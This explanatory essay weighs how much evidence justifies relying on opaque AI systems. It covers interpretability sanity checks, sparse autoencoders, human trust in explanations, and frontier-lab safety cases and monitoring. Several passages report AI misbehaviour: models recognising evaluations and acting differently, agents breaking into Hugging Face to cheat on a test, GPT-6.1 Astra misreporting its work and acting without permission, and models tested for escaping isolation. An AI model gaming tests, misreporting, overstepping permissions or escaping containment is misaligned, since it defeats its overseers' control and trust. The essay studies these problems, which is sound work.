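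The models' written reasoning suggests why. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, but often misjudged what the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect the warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so some of the gap may have other causes.

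The researchers needed records of real use to measure the gap, and few people outside a company have them. Their explanation of the gap relies on what the models wrote, so it can't account for cases where a model recognized the test without mentioning it. Internal readings could help with those cases, if researchers first check that the readings are accurate.

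## When an explanation gives false confidence

A hospital can find out whether a mole was cancerous, but it has no independent record of why its network classified it as it did. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) calls this the ground-truth problem. Because of it, an explanation can satisfy everyone who reads it and still mislead them.

Suppose a vendor tells a bank that its loan network relies on income. The statement may be false. It may be true but leave out that the network also relies on postcode. Or it may be true and complete, but the bank may wrongly conclude that a higher income makes people repay, when both income and repayment depend on having a steady job.

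### Heatmaps of a scrambled network

The simplest way to make a heatmap is to calculate how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the results are the weights, w₁ and w₂. If these are 5 and 0.1, the explanation gives the first input 50 times as much importance as the second. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers, the explanation changes too.

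In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps describe what an image network has learned. They made heatmaps for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and made the heatmaps again. Once all the weights are random, the network has lost everything it learned, so a heatmap that described what it had learned should change beyond recognition.

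*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, names two methods that failed because their heatmaps barely changed, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation traces the output back to the pixels but discards negative values along the way, and the resulting maps tend to show the outlines of objects. A simple edge detector also draws outlines, without using the network. Suppose a network labels a photograph "bird" and the heatmap neatly outlines the bird. If the map would look much the same for a network that had learned nothing, it has a Bayes factor of about 1 and is no evidence that the network recognizes birds. Most people who see the map will still think they have learned why the network chose that label.

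*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that scrambling the network changes the maps from all those that don't modify backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's result also depends on the images used. Its experiments used images containing both a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, because it highlighted whichever object the network had to name, and its maps for the trained networks looked different from those for a random network.

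This criticism of the test is fair, because when a picture contains a single object, a good heatmap and an edge detector may highlight much the same pixels, so their similarity proves little. But a doctor looking at one chest X-ray also can't tell from an outline of the lungs whether the network learned anything about lungs. Passing the test is also a low standard, because a heatmap that changes when the weights change depends on the network in some way but can still be wrong about which pixels matter.

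Another approach is to compare several explanation methods and trust what they agree on. Schuster and Boge think agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because all the methods may give the same wrong explanation. They therefore require each method to explain related cases consistently before they include it in the comparison. They add that consistency isn't sufficient either. The edge detector is a counterexample, because it is extremely consistent. Agreement between methods is good evidence only if the methods have different weaknesses.

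They also describe a trade-off that no test can remove. The most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description of it, which nobody can follow, and any shorter explanation leaves something out.

### Sparse autoencoders on networks that learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders, one of the tools in the auditing experiment, raise a similar problem. At each token in a text, a layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to approximate x as a weighted sum:

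x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, called the feature's direction, and each z measures how active that feature is. The autoencoder typically has many times more features than there are numbers in x, but training keeps almost all the z's at zero for any given token. One common method is to minimize

(squared error of the approximation) + λ × (sum of the z's)

where λ is the penalty for using features. Researchers use this method because they suspect that language models represent far more concepts than they have numbers per layer, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. If so, the autoencoder might recover those directions, and each feature would correspond to something a person can name, such as legal language.

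Nobody can read through tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model read passages on which each feature is active and write a short description of it. A language model then uses that description to predict where else the feature will be active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the equivalent of the scrambling test. They took Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and made copies with random weights that had the same average and spread as the real ones. These copies were useless at predicting text. Yet in many cases, especially in the larger models, features from the random copies got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models.

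A network that has learned nothing can still contain features that people can interpret. A token enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and even random weights turn similar lists into similar results. A random network can therefore easily contain a feature that is active on one particular word, and such a feature is very easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues, as a control, gave each token a new random list every time it appeared, the interpretability scores dropped to about chance.

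In the later layers of the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens, which suggests that they represented more abstract things, while features in the random copies stayed tied to one token or a few. The interpretability score didn't reflect this difference, because it measures only how well a short description fits. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and they point out that an autoencoder might be describing a random network quite accurately. But a high score shouldn't be treated as evidence that the network learned the thing described.

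Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried two stricter checks. In the first, they avoided the ground-truth problem by making artificial data from 3,200 directions they had chosen themselves, about 20 at a time, with some much more common than others. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the data. All four accounted for about 71% of its variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The directions they missed were the rare ones, which matters for auditors, who may well be looking for something a model rarely does.

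In the second check, they trained autoencoders on a real language model but forced every direction to stay near a random starting point. These restricted autoencoders did about as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 versus 0.72 on a test of editing facts. For example, an edit succeeds on that test if it makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

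"Near" is a loose description, because the directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. The model's lists have 2,304 numbers, and in a space that large two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a turn of 37 degrees leaves a lot of room for learning. Training the directions clearly helps, since when Korznikov and colleagues fixed the random directions completely, the variation explained fell from 85% to 58% in one type of autoencoder, and the editing score fell to about 0.6 in another. They present their results as a criticism of the usual scores rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and the results support only the criticism.

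### The part nobody examined

A faithful explanation can still give false confidence if it covers only part of the network. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no mechanism for deceiving people, though there could be one in the other 70%.

The report still provides some evidence. Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model contains such a mechanism. Suppose also that the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that the team would certainly recognize it if it saw it. A deceptive model then has a 70% chance of passing, so the Bayes factor for deception is 0.7, and the probability of deception falls from 10% to 7.2%. If the team would recognize the mechanism only half the time, the probability falls to 8.6%. In both cases, the report justifies only slightly more confidence than the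 team had before it started.

The real figure could be better or worse. A team that begins with the parts most closely tied to deception will learn more, but researchers tend to explain the easiest parts. Barez and colleagues warn that features with harmless descriptions can contribute to deception too, so a team that examines only the 1,000 most suspicious features may miss them. They suggest that auditors state which parts they examined and claim only that they found no deceptive mechanism there.

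Nobody can currently say what percentage of a large model has been explained, but there are rough indications. In 2024, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When OpenAI replaced the model's internal activity with the autoencoder's approximation, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation, so the missing part mattered a great deal. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced a large part of a much smaller model's calculation with interpretable features. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the texts.

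Features can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. One that seems to detect words beginning with S may be inactive on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. A monitor that tracked only the first feature would miss the word. If researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features recur.

In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of sparse autoencoders and linear probes on a practical task, recognizing harmful requests to a chatbot. A linear probe is a single weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, with weights chosen to separate labeled examples of harmful and harmless requests. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request it hadn't seen in training. No single autoencoder feature could recognize harmful requests adequately. A combination of about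 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This is fairly credible evidence, because the team had published a large collection of them the year before and had good reason to want them to work. It still found them helpful for noticing odd patterns in datasets, where a person can check each suggestion.

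The probe reads the model's internals but explains almost nothing, since it is just a long list of weights. People have to judge it by its test record, like any other black box. Its success shows that information from inside a model can be useful even when nobody understands it, and that an explanation people do understand can be less useful than a probe.

Neel Nanda, who worked on that study, drew a broader conclusion in his May 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that interpretability tools are too inaccurate and leave too much out for anyone to be highly confident that a model isn't deceptive. He was responding to some researchers' hope that interpretability would succeed where tests of behavior fail, because a sufficiently clever model could fake its answers but not its internal activity. To rule out deception, researchers would have to know that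 they hadn't missed anything, and Nanda saw no sign that they were close to this. He didn't think tests of behavior could provide high confidence either.

Nanda still wants people to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. Suppose that tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an internal monitor misses 20%. If they fail independently, only 2% get past both. But if the monitor misses every model that the tests miss, 10% still get through. Shared failures also undermined the plan to have separately written aircraft programs check one another. Nanda's case is stronger, though, because a test of behavior and a monitor of internal activity work so differently that they should often fail on different models. He also suggests using interpretability tools to investigate strange behavior after someone has noticed it, and to improve the tests, for example by suppressing a model's awareness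 that it is being tested.

Researchers had not settled the matter by November 2026. Barez and colleagues write that the idea that understanding a model helps make it safer is still largely an untested assumption. They report that current tools for reading internals don't clearly help automated investigators, which can also work just by sending the model messages and studying its replies. They recommend combining the two methods, much as Nanda does.

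### Right about the model, wrong about the world

Scientists often want to use a network to learn about something else, such as a disease. They train a network that predicts the disease well, use an explanation method to find which features it relies on, and conclude that those features play a part in the disease. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if the network is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful.

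Suppose, for example, that a lumberyard stacks its logs in a triangle, with one log in the top row, two in the next, and so on. A model learns to predict the number of logs from the number of rows, n, by calculating n(n + 1) ÷ 2. It correctly gives 5,050 for 100 rows, and it is correct for every other pile too. The model does multiply two numbers and halve the result, but that isn't how the workers built the pile. Another model could add up the rows one at a time, which is closer to what the workers did, and it would give the same answers.

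Reliability is how well the model's outputs match what happens in the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measure involves how the world produces its outcomes, so both models of the pile are fully reliable and have fully faithful explanations. A scientist who knows only that her model is reliable and its explanation is faithful can't tell which kind of model she has.

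Oh and Jin's more practical case is a shortcut that works in every hospital anyone can test. Patients with a disease may lie differently for an X-ray than healthy people do. A network that relies on posture will then pass every outside test, and an accurate explanation of it will mention posture. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show whether the network can detect the disease without that cue, but researchers may have to create the image deliberately. They would need to know what the disease looks like apart from the posture, and they can't learn that from the network.

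The argument is logically correct, but it may make reliability look less informative than it usually is. Oh and Jin compare models that agree with the world in every case, whereas a real scientist has seen only some cases. A model that works differently from the world will often fail somewhere, so each success under new conditions makes it somewhat more likely that the two work similarly. They could reply, correctly, that this inference relies on an assumption about how models tend to fail, which comes from outside the model. But scientists are entitled to reasonable assumptions of this kind.

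Oh and Jin don't object to using the model for prediction. A bank that wants its checks read correctly doesn't need the network to read as people do. Oh and Jin also accept that an explanation can suggest how a disease *might* work, if other evidence gives scientists a reason to take the suggestion seriously. They reject the claim that the explanation shows how the disease actually works.

In an earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Nick Oh (2024) defends post-hoc explanations against an objection from Rudin. Rudin argues that a separate explanation must be wrong about the model somewhere, since an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. Oh answers that science is full of useful simplifications. A short rule list also only approximates the world, and if people can learn from that, they can learn from an approximate explanation of a network.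 He asks scientists to say where the explanation stops being accurate and to test what it suggests.

The comparison is reasonable, but it overlooks an advantage of the rule list, which shows readers exactly what the model does. They can still be wrong about the world, but a post-hoc explanation can leave them wrong about the model as well.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues warned in 2021 that doctors will read what they want to believe into an explanation. Oh replies that human experts' explanations carry the same risk, and that we listen to experts anyway. That's true, but it doesn't make a doctor's mistaken confidence any less dangerous. Oh's better point is that people should check explanations from both experts and machines.

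His main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks to tell the two apart and used several explanation methods to see what the networks relied on. Most research on the disease focuses on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then directly measured the distance between fat cells and clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found that it was shorter in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and weight.

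This is a good use of an explanation because the measurements can be valid even if the heatmaps were inaccurate. But the measurements show only an association. Nearby fat cells might damage the clusters, the disease might attract fat cells, or something else might cause both, and more heatmaps won't distinguish these possibilities.

### A mechanism that doctors had checked

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how convincing a mechanism can be before anyone tests the outcome that matters. Many doctors were already prescribing two of the trial's drugs, encainide and flecainide, expecting to save lives by suppressing irregular heartbeats.

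The researchers checked the mechanism in each patient before assigning anyone to a group. They tried the drugs on the patients and kept only those whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. They then gave these patients either one of the two drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 8.3% of the patients on the drugs had died, compared with 3.5% of those on the placebo.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
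|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |

The first row is the most striking because the drugs were supposed to treat irregular heartbeats, but they could also cause more dangerous disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the accepted mechanism didn't include. The researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that part early too. In its first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who weren't taking it.

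An explanation of a network can encourage the same mistake. A hospital may learn, correctly, that a network predicts a patient's death partly from one abnormal blood test. If the hospital then assumes that correcting the abnormality will help the patient, it is guessing, and the network's accuracy is hardly any evidence that the guess is right. The hospital needs a trial of the treatment to find out whether it helps.

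Mechanisms are still useful despite the results of CAST. The proposed mechanism gave doctors good reason to investigate these drugs, and a later theory of how the drugs caused dangerous rhythms helped researchers recognize similar risks in others. The doctors' mistake was to rely on a plausible mechanism instead of counting deaths, which doesn't require a theory of the heart.

### How explanations affect the people who read them

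Even a completely accurate explanation can make people worse at noticing mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed this in experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same either way, and the formula was the whole model, so it was a faithful and complete explanation.

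People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's output, but the researchers didn't find that they followed the model's advice more closely when it was good. When the model made a large mistake, people who had seen the formula were less likely to correct it. For example, the model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. The formula should have made this mistake obvious. The researchers suspect that these participants had so much to look at that they paid less attention to how strange the apartment was.

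This result is a problem for one of the usual ways to evaluate explanations. Barez and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's usefulness as

(share of the model's outputs that people predict correctly with the explanation) − (share they predict correctly without it)

The two-fact formula would score well on this measure, but it made people worse at catching large errors. Barez and colleagues also propose measuring whether explanations help people fix a model's errors, which would be more useful to a hospital.

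The participants weren't estate agents and had little at stake in their answers. A professional who sees the same formula every day would soon learn that it handles bathrooms badly. The experiments are better evidence about people using an unfamiliar system than about experts who have used the same system for years.

In another 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. This resembles the guru effect, except that people were impressed by reasons they could read.

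An explanation with this effect can look helpful in a trial. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a doctor accepts 80% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. She is right in 74 cases (64 + 10). If an explanation makes her accept 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, she is right in 80 cases (72 + 8). She does better only because she has become more trusting of an AI that is usually right, but the hospital might conclude that the explanation helps her tell good advice from bad. If a new scanner then reduces the AI to 30 correct answers in 100 and her acceptance rates stay the same, she will be right in 55 cases with the explanation and 59 without it.

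Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to this. The experiments varied a lot, so some explanations could help and others do harm without this showing in the average. All the experiments were published by mid-2023, so few involved chatbots that can argue for their answers and respond to objections.

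To test whether an explanation gives doctors false confidence, a hospital can show them a set of cases that includes some it knows the system got wrong, and give the explanation to only half of the doctors. If the doctors with the explanation catch fewer of those errors, the hospital should leave it out, even if it accurately describes how the system reached its answer.

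## How much evidence is enough for a given use

How reliable we should think a system is depends on the evidence, but whether we should use it also depends on what people gain when it works and lose when it fails. A hospital might reasonably let a barely tested network write appointment reminders, because a patient who gets a confusing one can phone. The same hospital might reasonably refuse to let a network set chemotherapy doses, even if its staff were 99% sure that the doses were right.

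### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people need more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

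Richard Jeffrey replied three years later that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, and can instead report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. A tester could tell a bank that its check reader misreads at most 1% of checks, with 95% confidence, and the bank could decide whether that is good enough. Rudner had already objected that anyone who reports a probability accepts the claim that it is the right one. The tester also makes some judgments of her own, such as what counts as a misreading, but separating her job from the bank's is still useful because the same result can justify one use and not another.

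In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan applies inductive risk to networks that scientists use to explain phenomena. She compares a network that detects melanoma with one that guesses sexual orientation from photographs of faces. The second network's creators offered it as support for a theory that hormones influence sexual orientation before birth. The two networks are about equally opaque, but Sullivan thinks scientists need much more evidence before they accept the second as an explanation.

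People who rely on a network need, among other things, independent evidence that the patterns it finds are real features of the world. Sullivan calls this the external opacity problem. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, whereas the link between facial shape and sexual orientation is controversial. People have also used theories about faces to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people suffer discrimination in much of the world.

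Her internal opacity problem is whether scientists have correctly identified what the network relies on. When researchers made heatmaps for the sexual orientation network, they found that it relied heavily on makeup and hairstyle, so the network was poor evidence for a theory about facial shape.

Sullivan's example combines two reasons for demanding more evidence. A controversial claim starts out less probable, so it needs more evidence even if it could harm nobody. A claim that could cause harm also needs more evidence, however plausible it is at the start. Sullivan acknowledges that most methods of interpreting networks can mislead people, so perhaps no current method can meet her internal standard for the most sensitive claims.

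Her argument is about explanation, and she allows in a footnote that using a model may require less transparency in some high-stakes settings, so her argument doesn't show that a hospital must understand its melanoma network before using it. The external requirement clearly applies to use as well, since the network is accurate only on white skin and a hospital should test it on its own patients. The internal requirement applies only if studying the network is the best way to get the evidence the hospital lacks.

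### A rule for deciding

Here is an example with invented numbers. A bank is considering a network that approves money transfers without a human check. Each use gains the bank 1 unit in staff time, and each failure, meaning a fraudulent transfer that the network approves, costs 10,000 units. If the failure rate is p, the average gain per use is

1 − 10,000p

Relying on the network is worthwhile only if it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. The bank needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show this at 95% confidence (by the rule of three), and the trial conditions have to resemble those of actual use.

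The bank could reasonably accept less evidence. If it initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, then after n trials without a failure it should put the probability that the next trial fails at 1 ÷ (n + 2). After about 10,000 such trials, the bank could therefore expect to break even. But a network that fails once in 5,000 uses, twice the acceptable rate, has a 14% chance of passing 10,000 trials and a 0.25% chance of passing 30,000.

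A strict test also rejects good networks. A network that fails on average once in 20,000 uses would earn the bank half a unit per use, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. If the bank rejects every network that fails once, it will lose money by turning down networks worth using.

The bank can often reduce the evidence it needs by making failures less costly:

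| Arrangement | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| The bank can reverse 90% of failures for 100 units each | 1 in 1,090 | 3,300 |
| A check costing 0.2 units per use stops 99% of failures | 1 in 125 | 375 |
| The same check stops only 50% of failures | 1 in 6,250 | 19,000 |

In the second row, the average failure costs 1,090 units (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000). In the third row, the bank gains only 0.8 units per use, but the average failure costs 100. Because the check helps so much, the bank also needs good evidence that it works. The bank could test it by planting 300 fraudulent transfers. If the check stopped them all, that would show at 95% confidence that it stops at least 99% of transfers like those. But real fraud that fools the network might be harder to spot than fraud the bank invented.

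A human often provides this kind of check. Wood and Rebera describe a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing, so the mistake is harmless. If the same system controlled a weapon, a person might not have time to correct the mistake. They add that a human check can be worthless, because some processes are too fast for people to follow and people tend to defer to machines.

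Limited deployment limits the total loss while the bank collects evidence, but it doesn't change the acceptable failure rate. After 3,000 clean trials, the bank can be 95% confident that the network fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. At that rate, the bank would lose 9 units per use on average, or 9,000 units over 1,000 transfers and 9 million over a million. The bank could avoid even the smaller loss by recording the network's answers for a while without acting on them.

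It is hard to run trials of a chatbot that resemble real use. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in practice. A model may refuse a harmful request at first and then comply after the user gradually changes the context. If so, 30,000 refusals of single requests are weak evidence of how the model behaves in long conversations.

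### When one failure is too many

The rule compares averages, so it doesn't account for the risk that a bank goes bankrupt before later profits can make up for a loss. Suppose the bank has 5,000 units in reserve and uses the network that fails once in 20,000 transfers. The bank makes a profit on average, but there is a 22% chance that a failure during the first 5,000 transfers will bankrupt it.

Failures can also happen together. If a bank's 1,000 branches use copies of the same network, a criminal who finds a transfer that fools one copy can use it against all of them. The bank can't treat those failures as independent, and its loss could be far larger than any it saw in testing.

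These problems are most serious for the harms that AI developers worry about most. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose each use of a model gains $1 and one failure would cost $100 billion. The acceptable failure rate is then one in 100 billion, and showing that a model meets it would take 300 billion trials without a failure. A service with 100 million requests a day would need more than eight years to handle that many, and a failure during those years would cause the harm that the trials were meant to rule out.

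Developers can make the trials harmless by isolating the model from the outside world. But isolation also makes the trials different from real use, and no number of isolated trials can rule out that this difference affects how the model behaves.

### Contesting a decision

People also want transparency for reasons unrelated to reliability. Suppose a bank had a neural network that was never wrong about who would repay a loan. A rejected applicant could still want to know whether the bank had used information it had no right to use, who was responsible for the decision, and what she could do to get a loan.

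*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three purposes of explanations. Justification concerns whether a bank should use a model at all. Recourse tells an applicant what she could change to get a different answer next time. Contestability gives her information she can use to demand that the bank revoke the decision it has already made. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires safeguards for people subject to certain automated decisions, including the right to contest the decision and to have a human intervene.

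The burden of proof also differs. The bank and the developer have to show that the model is reliable overall, whereas the applicant has to find a mistake in her own case. If the model is right 99.9% of the time and she is one of the exceptions, its record makes it harder for her to convince anyone that it made a mistake.

Many researchers want to give applicants counterfactual explanations, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income were $5,000 higher." A program can produce these by changing the inputs and watching the output, without examining the network's internals. They are useful for recourse, meaning what an applicant can change to get a better outcome, but can be nearly useless for contesting a decision. If the bank's records list a default that never happened, the explanation could still be true, and the applicant might never learn about the default.

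Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants try a limited number of changes of their own. This would help an applicant who already suspected what was wrong. The bank should also show her the data it holds about her, since she can't ask about a false default she doesn't know is there.

Developers may also have chosen the wrong thing to predict. Huang and Grote cite a case in which a model predicted healthcare costs as a proxy for healthcare needs. Such a model could predict costs perfectly and still direct care away from sick people whose past care had cost little. Anyone who knows what the model predicts can raise this objection without knowing its weights.

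An institution can publish the target and the rules, show people their records, and give somebody the authority to reverse a decision, all without understanding its network. But it can't give the actual reasons for a decision without that understanding. US law, for instance, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. A lender that uses a table of points can read the reasons off the table, but one that uses a large network needs a faithful explanation and may have no good way to check whether it has one.

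### When institutions can take responsibility

Huang and Grote report that some philosophers object that a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a higher standard than people apply to public services or even to good scientific practice. Others doubt that ordinary people could make much use of the explanations, because interpreting them takes knowledge of both statistics and the subject.

On this view, tested performance and responsible institutions can be enough. Huang and Grote describe a division of labor in which experts document, test, audit and monitor a model, and the public receives assurance that they have done this properly. Most people already trust science in this way. The view resembles computational reliabilism but also specifies who must do the checking.

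Institutions can meet other obligations too. A bank can put a named manager in charge of the network, compensate people for mistakes, and have an employee decide appeals by reading the applicant's file afresh, which doesn't require knowing why the network refused the loan. This seems a good answer for loans, but it is much less convincing when the harm is permanent. It also depends on experts testing the system. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model before researchers at the University of Michigan published their disappointing results.

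### Learning to handle a system

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that soldiers and doctors should think of themselves as handlers of opaque systems, like the handlers of working dogs. A handler doesn't know how a dog's brain works, but she learns from training with it what it does well and when it is likely to make mistakes. She is also responsible for what happens when she uses the dog. Responsibility therefore doesn't require transparency, although it would be unfair to blame a handler for a failure nobody could have foreseen, especially if the developer had just updated the system.

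Wood also distinguishes trust in a system's performance from moral trust. For example, a weapon might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles but ignore any civilians nearby. A weapon that strikes less often because it protects civilians could be less reliable at hitting vehicles and still be better. But if the task is defined as striking only lawful targets, and only when the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, then the first weapon is unreliable.

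Wood and Rebera defend a similar view about judgment. They argue that experienced people notice morally important features of a situation that no set of rules could capture, and that if anyone could codify this ability, developers would probably have programmed it already. This argument is weak because neural networks learn many abilities that nobody can write down as rules. A better argument for keeping a human involved is that she often has information the system lacks. For instance, an officer may know that a ceasefire starts in an hour.

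Users may learn from experience to recognize a system's common failures, but not its rare ones. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop good intuitions only if their surroundings are regular enough to predict and they get enough feedback to learn from. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses and a doctor uses it 50 times a day, she will see about one failure every 200 working days. That is too little feedback for her to learn a pattern, and she will probably stop looking for failures long before the next one. Hospitals could give her practice cases, as airlines train pilots for emergencies in simulators, but those cases could only include failures that somebody has already discovered.

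### How OpenAI argues for continuing to train

The companies that build the most advanced models have to decide whether to rely on systems they don't fully understand. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

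On September 28, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning of a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets safety cases as the long-term goal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

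Some of OpenAI's proposals concern the model's behavior. It recommends that developers review the training data, penalize models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and track whether models recognize when they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

Other proposals rely on safeguards outside the model, such as running it in an isolated environment and keeping records that nobody can alter. A Chinese account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that training should stop automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. Someone from another team should write a report looking for flaws in the safety argument, and each senior reviewer should be able to veto the training run. These rules would make it harder for a team to approve its own work, but everyone with a veto would be an OpenAI employee.

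OpenAI's clearest use of internals is in monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They send anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. As with the probe that recognized harmful requests, OpenAI has to judge these classifiers by their test results.

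The argument depends more on containing the model than on understanding it. This is sensible, because people designed the isolated environments and can inspect them. But a capable model may look for a way out, so an environment that held one model may not hold the next. OpenAI tests the environments by having its strongest models try to escape. The September guidelines apply only to training, so customers can't treat them as an argument that a finished model is safe to use.

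OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment, a model's tendency to do what people intend, to prevent harm. It therefore limits deployment by keeping models isolated during training and requiring a safety review before employees can use them for practical work, and another before wider release. As a model gets more access to the world, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment and other controls. The argument for safety then depends more on how the model will behave, at a stage when its mistakes could do more harm.

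OpenAI has at least shown that bad results can stop a release. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in internal tests. The new model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI based the decision on the model's behavior, without needing to know what caused it. Withholding a model takes much less evidence than releasing one, because a few serious failures can be enough to justify it.

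Anthropic's internal readings of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggested that the model recognized many of its tests, which is a reason to be more cautious about the behavioral evidence. The readings are useful for that reason, even though they don't show that the model is safe.

### Outside evaluators

Customers have to take a company's word for most of this evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, the nonprofit that caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating. The Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA, says six METR employees have office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the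 model's architecture.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Even an evaluator who fully closed that gap would not know how the model reaches its outputs if Anthropic doesn't know. But METR could check whether Anthropic ran the tests it described and whether it left out any bad results. It could use records of the model's behavior, any readings of its internals, and interviews with the staff who maintain the safeguards.

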